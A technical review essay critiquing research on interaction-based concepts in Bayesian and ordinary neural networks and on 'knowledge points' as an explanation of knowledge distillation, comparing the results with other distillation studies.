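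The independence assumption is a more serious problem. Ren and colleagues justify it by saying that two concepts usually overlap little. But two random subsets of the same ten variables share 2.5 variables on average, and Butler and colleagues found that large interactions usually occur alongside interactions among subsets of their variables.

The conclusion can fail when concepts overlap. For the concepts {1}, {2} and {1,2} with σ/τ = 0.1, the independence assumption implies that the pair should be about half as strong as each single variable. Solving the regression with the overlap included gives 0.99y for each single variable and −0.98y for the pair. Together the three terms behave like an OR, so the output stays close to y when noise disturbs either variable. Noise favours this kind of redundancy, which the Harsanyi dividend represents as larger concepts with alternating signs, as in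 the example of the ten blue patches. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that noise favours low orders in general, and the claim about BNNs depends on the experiments.

### Comparing BNNs with ordinary networks

Ren and colleagues made three comparisons:

- They trained a BNN and built an ordinary network from its mean weights.
- They trained an ordinary network and turned it into a BNN by adding weight noise, with the same variance throughout each layer. They took the variances from the BNN they had already trained.
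- They trained a LeNet of each kind separately on CIFAR-10 and compared them when both had reached the same training accuracy, at 60%, 65%, 70% and 75%.

For each order, they averaged the absolute value of the dividends over inputs and sets of variables. They report that high-order concepts were much weaker in the BNN in every comparison.

Only the LeNet comparison tests whether training with weight noise leads to different concepts. Adding noise to a finished network shows how noise changes its output, but not what it would have learned if trained with noise. Removing the noise from a BNN has the same limitation, because the networks with and without noise come from the same training run.

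Averaging predictions across sampled networks could also weaken a BNN's interactions at every order. The group averages the probabilities from ten sampled networks, then scores the output by its log odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the correct class's probability to that of all the others combined). Suppose nine networks give the correct class a probability of 0.999 and one gives it 0.5. The log odds of the average are 2.9, compared with 6.9 for each of the nine. Equal training accuracy doesn't remove this effect, since equally accurate networks can differ in confidence.

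If concepts of all orders weakened by the same proportion, the BNN would be less confident but no simpler. Ren and colleagues discuss the results only for high-order concepts. Comparing the BNN with an average of ten ordinary networks would help separate the effect of weight noise from that of averaging.

The image experiments are also limited by their use of masking. To keep the computation manageable, the group used 12 patches near the centre of each image as the variables and masked all the others. On CIFAR-10, 52 of 64 patches were always missing, so the measurements describe how the networks respond to mostly blank images.

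Ren and colleagues present the result as a tendency, not a limit on what a BNN can represent. An ordinary network is a BNN with zero weight variance, and training can reduce the variance if a task requires complex concepts. In the training objective, the classification loss adds up over all the examples, while the penalty for reducing a weight's variance stays the same. With more data, a reduction in classification loss can more easily outweigh this penalty, so the tendency should weaken. The experiments don't test this prediction.

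### Does avoiding complexity help?

The group's case that the tendency may be useful begins with generalization. Huilin Zhou and colleagues, also in Zhang's group, proposed in 2023 to compare each concept's average effect on training examples with its average effect on test examples. The similarity is 1 if the two sets of effects match exactly and 0 if they have nothing in common. Ren and colleagues applied this measure to ordinary 8-layer networks:

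| Order | Census | TV news |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| 7 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 0.38 | 0.15 |

The decline is steady and large, but some of it may be measurement noise. Because high-order dividends are sensitive to noise, their averages would match less well even between two samples of the same data. Comparing two halves of the training set would show how much of the decline is unrelated to generalization.

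The evidence on adversarial attacks is weaker. Ren and colleagues attacked two BNNs and the ordinary networks built from their mean weights, changing each input in 20 small steps, each in the direction most likely to cause an error. On Census, the BNN classified 77.5% of the attacked examples correctly and the ordinary network 75.2%. On TV news, the figures were 53.5% and 50.5%. A BNN's random weights give the attacker noisier information about which way to change the input, and this could explain gaps of two or three percentage points even if both networks encoded the same concepts.

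They also cite Jie Ren and colleagues (2021), who found that attacks mainly affect high-order interactions. Ren's team measured pairwise interactions, whose order is the size of the context. The Harsanyi dividend is a component of that measure, so the finding is relevant, but it doesn't directly concern concepts with many variables.

Deng and colleagues went further in 2025 by changing the interactions, using training losses that encourage or suppress pairwise interactions of chosen orders. Models steered towards small contexts generalized and resisted attacks better, while models steered towards large contexts fitted the training data better and captured more of its structure. This intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation, though order again means context size. The results also suggest that simplicity has drawbacks, which fits Ren and colleagues' remark that it is hard to say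 whether the BNN's tendency to avoid complex patterns is a disadvantage.

### Training as falling noise

The group next applied the same ideas to ordinary networks. In *Towards the Difficulty for a Deep Neural Network to Learn Concepts* (NeurIPS 2023), Liu, Deng and colleagues offered a theoretical explanation of why these networks also learn simple concepts more easily than complex ones. In 2024 the group described two phases of training. Before training, the random initial weights produce mostly medium-order interactions. In the first phase, medium- and high-order interactions fade while low-order ones grow. The second phase starts around when the gap between test and training loss begins to widen, and during it the network gradually learns interactions of increasingly high order.

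In *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain the second phase by treating training as a gradual reduction of noise in the network's parameters. They take the finished network's concepts as the target and calculate which concept strengths would best fit its outputs over all 2ⁿ masked versions of an input if the activations were noisy. High noise represents an early point in training, and with zero noise the best-fitting strengths are those of the finished network.

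This regression has many targets, unlike the one in the Bayesian paper, so a stable concept can't simply replace an unstable one. It still assumes that the noise in different concepts is independent. It also uses a different noise formula, in which the dividend amplifies independent output noise by 2^|S|, so order 10 is 512 times as noisy as order 1. Ren and colleagues cite the Bayesian paper's experiments as support for exponential growth. The derivation doesn't depend on the Bayesian theorem, so that theorem's problems don't affect it. But independent output noise is a doubtful model of noisy parameters, because changing the weights tends to move the outputs for similar masked inputs together.

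In a simplified version of the model that ignores the overlap between concepts, a concept of order k reaches a fraction 1/(1 + 4ᵏσ²) of its final strength, where σ² is now the noise level in the outputs. The fraction is smaller for larger concepts because they are noisier and are active in fewer of the masked inputs. At σ = 0.1, it is 96% for order 1 and 9% for order 5. When the noise falls to σ = 0.01, high orders catch up, and the fractions are nearly 100% and 91%. Ren and colleagues check the corresponding pattern in the full model numerically for several values of n.

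They then compared the theory with image networks, BERT models and a 3D network during training, and found that it closely matched how interaction strength was distributed over the orders. However, they took the target concepts from the finished network and chose the noise level at each point in training to give the best match. The theory therefore doesn't predict whether or when a network will learn high-order concepts. The match is still some evidence for the theory, because a single adjustable number reproduced a whole distribution. The theory explains less about the first phase, which it describes as the removal of random initial patterns.

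### Later revisions and a competing account

The group has since revised its view of the link between order and overfitting. In *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say it is not enough to claim that high-order interactions generalize worse. In their account, interactions that generalize are mostly of low order, while those that don't are mostly of medium order, with few of very low or very high order.

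The number of possible sets of each size helps to explain this shape. Ten variables form 252 sets of five but only ten sets of nine, so patterns scattered at random will mostly be of medium order. If the outputs contain independent noise, the total strength of the resulting interactions peaks at order 6. Cheng and colleagues also note that the same shape follows if the new interactions act like random noise on most training examples. This needn't contradict the Bayesian paper, which averages interaction strength over the sets of each order instead of adding it up.

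Overfitting also seems to vary across training examples. *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* (2025) reports that only some examples acquire high-order interactions in the later phase, and that the positive and negative effects of these interactions largely cancel out.

In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues found the two phases again in a VGG-16 image network trained for 256 epochs (passes through the data) on Tiny ImageNet. To measure generalization, they trained two networks on separate halves of the training set and counted an interaction as generalizable if both networks had it with the same sign. The generalizable share of interaction strength was above 70% at order 1 and 32.75% at order 6. Some of the unmatched interactions may still generalize, because the overlap is also reduced by differences between training runs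 and by the instability that Chen and colleagues found in extracting AND and OR interactions.

According to *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025), networks first fit the data quickly and then slowly compress what they have learned, discarding information that the task doesn't need. In this account the slow phase is essential for generalization, whereas Zhang's group associates the later phase of training with overfitting. The two accounts may describe different training conditions. Measuring interactions in a network that starts to generalize only late in training would be a useful test, since the group's theory implies that the network's high-order interactions should weaken as its performance on new data improves.

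## Knowledge distillation and the count of knowledge points

Knowledge distillation trains a student network to reproduce what a teacher network computes. The teacher is typically larger, and engineers use distillation to get a cheaper network that performs almost as well. Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026), in *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, write the usual training loss as

$$\xi\,\ell(y_T,y_S)+(1-\xi)\,\ell(y,y_S)$$

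where y_S is the student's prediction, y_T the teacher's, y the true label and ℓ a measure of error. The weight ξ sets how far the student follows the teacher instead of the label. A teacher's prediction contains more than a label does. For a photo labelled "husky" it might give 70% to husky and 25% to wolf, which tells the student that the two look alike.

A student can also copy the teacher's features, the activity of a hidden layer. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) traces output copying to Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues and feature copying to Adriana Romero and colleagues, both in 2015. Zhang's group mainly studies feature copying. In *Explaining Knowledge Distillation by Quantifying the Knowledge*, they pick a layer near the end of the network and train the student's layers up to that point to minimise ‖f_T(x) − f_S(x)‖², the squared distance between the two networks' features.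 They then freeze those layers and train the rest on the labels, so everything the chosen layer encodes comes from the teacher. The baseline network has the same architecture as the student but learns from the raw data alone. In most experiments the teacher has that architecture too, so distillation doesn't compress the network.

The follow-up, *Quantifying the Knowledge in a DNN to Explain Knowledge Distillation for Classification*, restricts the explanation to feature copying. The group argues that a short list of class scores contains little about the teacher's features and mostly indicates which examples the teacher is confident about, so the student concentrates on easy ones. They tested this with students that copied the outputs of ten-class teachers, and all four had fewer knowledge points on the object than their baselines (31.0 against 36.2 for VGG-11). Students that copied scores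 for 200 bird species had more. This fits the idea that longer outputs give the student more information, but a count of points doesn't measure which examples a student concentrated on.

### From noise to a count

The measure is based on how much noise each part of an image can take before a layer's features change. For one image and one layer, the group computes it as follows:

1. Divide the image into a 16 × 16 grid and add independent Gaussian noise to the pixels, with one standard deviation σ_i for each cell.
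2. Adjust all the σ_i by gradient descent so that the noise is as large as possible while the features stay nearly fixed.
3. Convert each σ_i into an entropy, H_i = log σ_i + ½ log(2πe).
4. Average the entropies of the background cells to get H̄, and count a cell as a knowledge point if H̄ − H_i is greater than a threshold b.

The loss in step 2 is

$$\frac{1}{\delta_f^2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x')-f(x)\|^2-\alpha\sum_i H_i$$

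where x′ is the noisy image, α balances the two aims, and δ_f² is how much the features vary under a small fixed amount of noise. A high entropy means that the layer has discarded the cell's information, since many different contents would produce the same features.

The constant ½ log(2πe) cancels in step 4, so b sets a limit on a ratio of noise levels. The group mostly sets b to 0.2, and e^(−0.2) is about 0.82, so a cell counts as a knowledge point if it tolerates at least about 18% less noise than a typical background cell. This is a low threshold for a region whose information is supposed to be "significantly less discarded".

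This measure gives each cell its own entropy and adds the entropies up, so it can't show whether a layer uses two cells jointly, as an interaction measure would.

The method produces something closer to a sensitivity map. If the features respond roughly linearly to the noise, the σ_i that minimise the loss are inversely proportional to the size of the layer's gradient with respect to each cell. A knowledge point is then a cell to which the layer is more sensitive than it is to the background. "Knowledge" is a generous term for this, because a network that mistakes a shadow on a wing for a marking is sensitive there too. The count also measures area, so a bird's head that covers six cells can supply six points, although the 2020 paper calls each point a "visual concept".

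In 2022, the group checked that the measure doesn't depend on the scale of the weights. They multiplied the weights and biases of one layer by 4 and divided the next layer's weights by 4, which leaves the network's output unchanged. This rescaling changed gradient-based explanations but not the entropies. The entropies stay the same because the formula divides by δ_f², which cancels any change in the scale of the features. Comparing networks requires this property, but it removes only one source of spurious differences.

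### Three hypotheses

The group's reasoning is that a teacher presents all of its features at once, whereas a network that learns from labels has to try features out. It might respond to the tree branch behind a bird for a while and then drop it. From this they derive three hypotheses, each with its own measure:

- **The student has more knowledge points on the object.** The measures are the number of foreground points and λ, the share of all points that lie in the foreground.
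- **It learns different points at similar times.** For each image, the group finds the epoch with the most foreground points and adds up how far the weights have moved by then, as a multiple of their initial size. A low mean of this "weight distance" over images indicates fast learning, and a low variance indicates simultaneous learning.
- **It tries and drops fewer points.** The measure is ρ, the number of foreground points at the end of training divided by the number of distinct ones that the network held after any epoch.

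The weight distance compares whole images with each other. It doesn't directly test whether a network learns a bird's head and tail together.

### What the group found

The group trained AlexNet, three VGG networks and three ResNets on bird photographs (CUB200-2011), land mammals from ILSVRC-2013 and objects from Pascal VOC 2012. These are some of the results for birds in the first fully connected layer, with the student's value before the baseline's:

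| Network | Foreground points | λ | Mean weight distance | ρ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 36.6 / 24.1 | 0.90 / 0.81 | 8.35 / 4.81 | 0.57 / 0.52 |
| VGG-11 | 30.7 / 24.3 | 0.75 / 0.70 | 1.21 / 2.01 | 0.56 / 0.55 |
| VGG-16 | 43.8 / 22.5 | 0.84 / 0.68 | 0.64 / 2.38 | 0.66 / 0.50 |
| VGG-19 | 40.7 / 22.4 | 0.80 / 0.67 | 0.66 / 2.33 | 0.60 / 0.47 |
| ResNet-50 | 43.0 / 42.2 | 0.81 / 0.79 | 24.43 / 20.78 | 0.48 / 0.53 |
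| ResNet-152 | 44.8 / 45.6 | 0.79 / 0.81 | 26.35 / 36.92 | 0.48 / 0.54 |

The student had more foreground points than its baseline in more than 40 of 49 comparisons across networks, layers and image sets. The gain was large for AlexNet and the VGG networks. On the bird images, the ResNets gained almost nothing, and the ResNet-152 student had slightly fewer points than its baseline in all three layers. The ResNet baselines already had about as many points as the distilled VGG-16, so there may have been little left to gain.

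The evidence on learning speed is weaker. The group blames the failures on the shallowness of AlexNet and VGG-11, which they think lets these networks learn more from raw data without overfitting. But the worst failure is ResNet-50, where the mean weight distance in the third fully connected layer is 927 for the student and 111 for the baseline.

Failures on ρ also occur in deeper networks, including both ResNets in the table and VGG-16 in its second layer on the mammals (0.32 against 0.43).

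Even where students have a higher ρ, as predicted, this doesn't show that they drop fewer points. The VGG-16 student ends with 43.8 points and a ρ of 0.66, so it had roughly 66 different points during training and dropped about 22. The baseline ends with 22.5 points and a ρ of 0.50, so it had about 45 and also dropped about 22. For AlexNet, the same calculation gives about 28 dropped points for the student and 22 for the baseline. These figures are approximate because they combine averages, but the students' higher ρ seems to come from having more points at the end.

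### The pretrained teachers

In these experiments, the group first trained the teachers on ImageNet, a large image collection with 1,000 categories, and then fine-tuned them on the birds, mammals or objects. It trained the baselines from scratch. The gap between student and baseline therefore reflects both distillation and the extra images, which influence the student through the teacher.

The group also ran a smaller test with VGG-16 teachers trained from scratch. The last column gives the student's gain over its baseline in the main experiment:

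| Images and layer | Teacher | Student | Baseline | Gain | Gain with pretrained teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birds, first | 34.0 | 29.6 | 22.5 | 7.1 | 21.3 |
| Birds, second | 34.6 | 32.9 | 23.3 | 9.6 | 13.5 |
| Birds, third | 34.0 | 29.8 | 23.3 | 6.5 | 9.1 |
| Mammals, first | 36.8 | 36.0 | 36.5 | −0.5 | 20.2 |
| Mammals, second | 38.8 | 42.7 | 36.4 | 6.4 | −0.6 |

On the birds, only a third of the gain remains in the first layer, compared with about 70% in the later layers. On the mammals, there is no gain in the first layer without pretraining or in the second layer with it. The mammal baseline's second-layer count also differs between the two experiments (36.4 and 38.4), so differences of a point or two, like those for the ResNets, may be noise.

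Some of the remaining difference between student and baseline on the bird images may come from data augmentation, which enlarges the training set with altered copies of the images. The group used it for the teachers trained from scratch. For students and baselines, they mention it only for the mammal and Pascal VOC images. If they trained the bird baseline without it, the student still benefited indirectly through its teacher.

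On the mammals, the student has more knowledge points than its teacher in the second layer, which copying alone can't explain. The group attributes this to the teacher's higher average background entropy, H̄. But by their definition, a higher H̄ makes it easier for a cell to count as a knowledge point, so it should have raised the teacher's count.

Another experiment from 2022 adds to the suspicion about pretraining. The group fine-tuned a pretrained VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet without a teacher and compared it with a VGG-16 trained from scratch. The fine-tuned network gained foreground points faster and dropped fewer of the ones it had tried. The hypotheses attribute these effects to distillation, but here pretraining produced them without it.

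A natural control for the main experiment would be a network with the same architecture, pretrained and fine-tuned in the ordinary way. In this design, that network is the teacher, and the main results don't include its count of knowledge points.

### Labels and thresholds

The group presents the lack of human annotation as a strength. Nobody has to name the concepts, but someone does have to mark the object, to calculate H̄ and to decide which points are relevant. ILSVRC has no outlines of its objects, so the group treated everything inside the bounding box as foreground, including any background in it. They also treat the background as irrelevant to the task, though water behind a bird is a clue to its species.

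They tested the threshold and the grid size on VGG-16 and VGG-19, the two networks with the largest gains on the bird images. For VGG-16, the student had 54.5 points against the baseline's 26.4 at b = 0.15, and 34.7 against 19.9 at b = 0.25. The student loses 36% of its points over this range and the baseline 25%, so a larger share of the student's points lie close to the threshold. The range is narrow, since a point needs 14% less noise than the background to count at b = 0.15 and 22% less at b = 0.25. With 8 × 8 and 28 × 28 grids, the student had about 1.6 times as many points as the baseline, compared with 1.9 times for the standard grid.

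The group also reports that λ correlates with accuracy, but they measured this across training epochs within distilled students. Most things that improve during training correlate with accuracy, so this is weak evidence that a finished student outperforms its baseline because its λ is higher. The results tables don't test that link either, because they compare students and baselines on knowledge points and not on accuracy.

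### Larger teachers, text and point clouds

The 2022 extension includes students smaller than their teachers. A VGG-11 student had 34.1 foreground points with a VGG-11 teacher, 37.1 with a VGG-16 and 41.4 with a VGG-19. These are clear gains over the baseline's 25.5, but the teachers were again pretrained.

For text, the teachers were pretrained BERT models, and the group marked the relevant words by hand. On the question-answering set SQuAD, the student had 8.5 relevant words per input, compared with 3.6 for the baseline. On the film-review sentences of SST-2, it had 1.3 relevant words versus 0.7 for the baseline. It also had more irrelevant words there, 1.1 versus 0.8.

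The results for 3D point clouds are mixed. The group built scenes by adding stray points from other objects to each object, and gave the teacher ten times as much training data as the student and the baseline. But the student had fewer foreground knowledge points than the baseline in three of eight comparisons. In one layer of DGCNN, the student had 54 and the baseline had 119. The group says the hypotheses hold "in general", which is fair for the weight distance but not for the number of knowledge points.

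### An independent measurement

Adhane, Dehshibi and colleagues (2024), in *On Explaining Knowledge Distillation*, object that knowledge points need foreground labels and that entropy may be unreliable when the data are highly correlated. Neighbouring pixels are usually correlated, but the noise in Zhang's measure is independent from pixel to pixel.

Their own method, UniCAM, compares a student with a "base model" of the same architecture trained only on raw data. It removes what the two networks' features have in common and draws a heat map of what remains. To measure relevance, they score from 0 to 1 how strongly a network's features depend on a numerical representation of the correct label's meaning.

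In their main experiment, the teacher and students were all ResNet-50s, and the teacher also served as the base model. On photos of cats and dogs, the relevance score in the last block of layers was 0.014 for the base model, 0.086 for a student trained to match its outputs and 0.095 for one trained to match its features. All these scores are low, but the students score higher than the base model in nearly every layer, and the heat maps show them focusing more on the animal.

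This result supports the claim that distilled networks attend more to the object. It is harder to explain by copying, because the teacher's features were no better than the base model's and the student did better than the teacher. The student that copied outputs did nearly as well as the one that copied features, even though it had only two classes to copy and Zhang's group expects such short outputs to pass on little about features.

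Distillation lowered the score when the teacher was much larger than the student. A ResNet-18 taught by a ResNet-101 scored 0.0052 in the last block, compared with 0.0063 for its base model. With a ResNet-50 as an intermediate teacher, the score rose to 0.0082. Zhang's group found no such drop, but the teachers in their test were closer in size to the students.

### Does distillation only speed up training?

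Xie and colleagues argue that distillation speeds up training but does not produce a better network. They prove this for generalized linear models, a family that includes logistic regression, when the student receives only some of the teacher's input variables.

Suppose that inputs of a certain kind belong to class 1 in 70% of cases. A student that learns from labels sees a 1 or a 0 each time, so its updates pull it back and forth. An ideal teacher answers 0.7 every time. Both students converge to the same solution, but the distilled one gets there with less random error. If C is the variability of the updates with labels and C′ with a teacher, then at the solution

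$$C-C'\succeq\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x)\,vv^{T}\bigr]$$

where v is the part of the input that the student sees. The benefit is therefore largest when the labels are noisy and disappears when the input determines the label.

They then tested the prediction on language models, with GPT-2 medium as the teacher and GPT-2 small as the student. They sorted the text by how uncertain the next word was. The distilled student reached a given loss in fewer steps on every subset, and the reduction was largest on the most uncertain text. According to Xie and colleagues, Busbridge and colleagues found in 2025 that with enough data, a distilled student does no better than the same model trained on the true labels, even when its teacher is chosen optimally.

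This account is consistent with the claim by Zhang's group that distilled networks often learn faster, but it conflicts with the idea that they end up with more knowledge. Two networks with the same final weights would have the same knowledge points. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the proofs cover simple models that copy outputs, and deep networks can reach different solutions. A teacher pretrained on other data can also give the student information that the student's labels don't contain. Xie's account would predict no gain where the teacher has no such advantage, which matches the result for mammals in the first layer.

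### Language models

*A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of distillation used for language models. The student learns from the teacher's probabilities for each word piece in token-level distillation, from whole texts the teacher has written in sequence-level distillation, and from the teacher's written reasoning in rationale distillation. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports that most recent distillation of language models uses text that the teacher generates. A student trained this way has no access to the teacher's features, so the 2022 explanation doesn't cover it.

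Copying probabilities can still transfer much about how a teacher works. *Short Data, Long Context* (2026) examines students that learn to handle long texts from a long-context teacher while training only on short ones. It attributes this to information about word positions that passes through the teacher into its output probabilities. This is compatible with the distinction Zhang's group draws between short and long outputs, since a language model's output is long, with a probability for every word piece in its vocabulary.

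The transfer depends on keeping the detail in those probabilities. Engineers often make them more even with a "temperature" setting. In tests with two small GPT-style models, *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found that raising the temperature from 1 to 4 mostly made the student less similar to its teacher. Raising it indefinitely would make all the probabilities equal, and the student would learn nothing from them.

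The premise that teachers help because they know more is also in doubt. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* points to a growing body of work in which the teacher doesn't have to be stronger than the student, and attributes success to a few controllable design choices as well as the teacher's strength. Zhang's first hypothesis assumes a teacher with more relevant knowledge points than the baseline, so it can't explain why a weaker teacher would help.

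### From knowledge points to interactions

The 2022 fine-tuning test applied knowledge points to pretraining. Xu Cheng, the first author of the 2020 distillation paper, returned to pretraining in *Why pre-training is beneficial for downstream classification tasks?* (Jiang, Cheng and Li, 2024). That paper represents knowledge by Harsanyi dividends instead of knowledge points, so it needs no foreground labels.

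Jiang and colleagues attached a new linear classifier to a frozen pretrained network to find the interactions it could already use for the new task, and compared these with the interactions after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned networks discarded more than twice as much interaction strength as they kept. Networks trained from scratch acquired on average only 13% to 45% of what the fine-tuned ones had kept. Fine-tuned networks also approached their final interactions faster and more steadily, which extends the distillation papers' ideas about learning speed and detours to fine-tuning. Jiang and colleagues attribute the benefit of pretraining to knowledge from a very large dataset that a small one can't easily supply. The pretrained teachers had the same advantage over the baselines in the distillation experiments.
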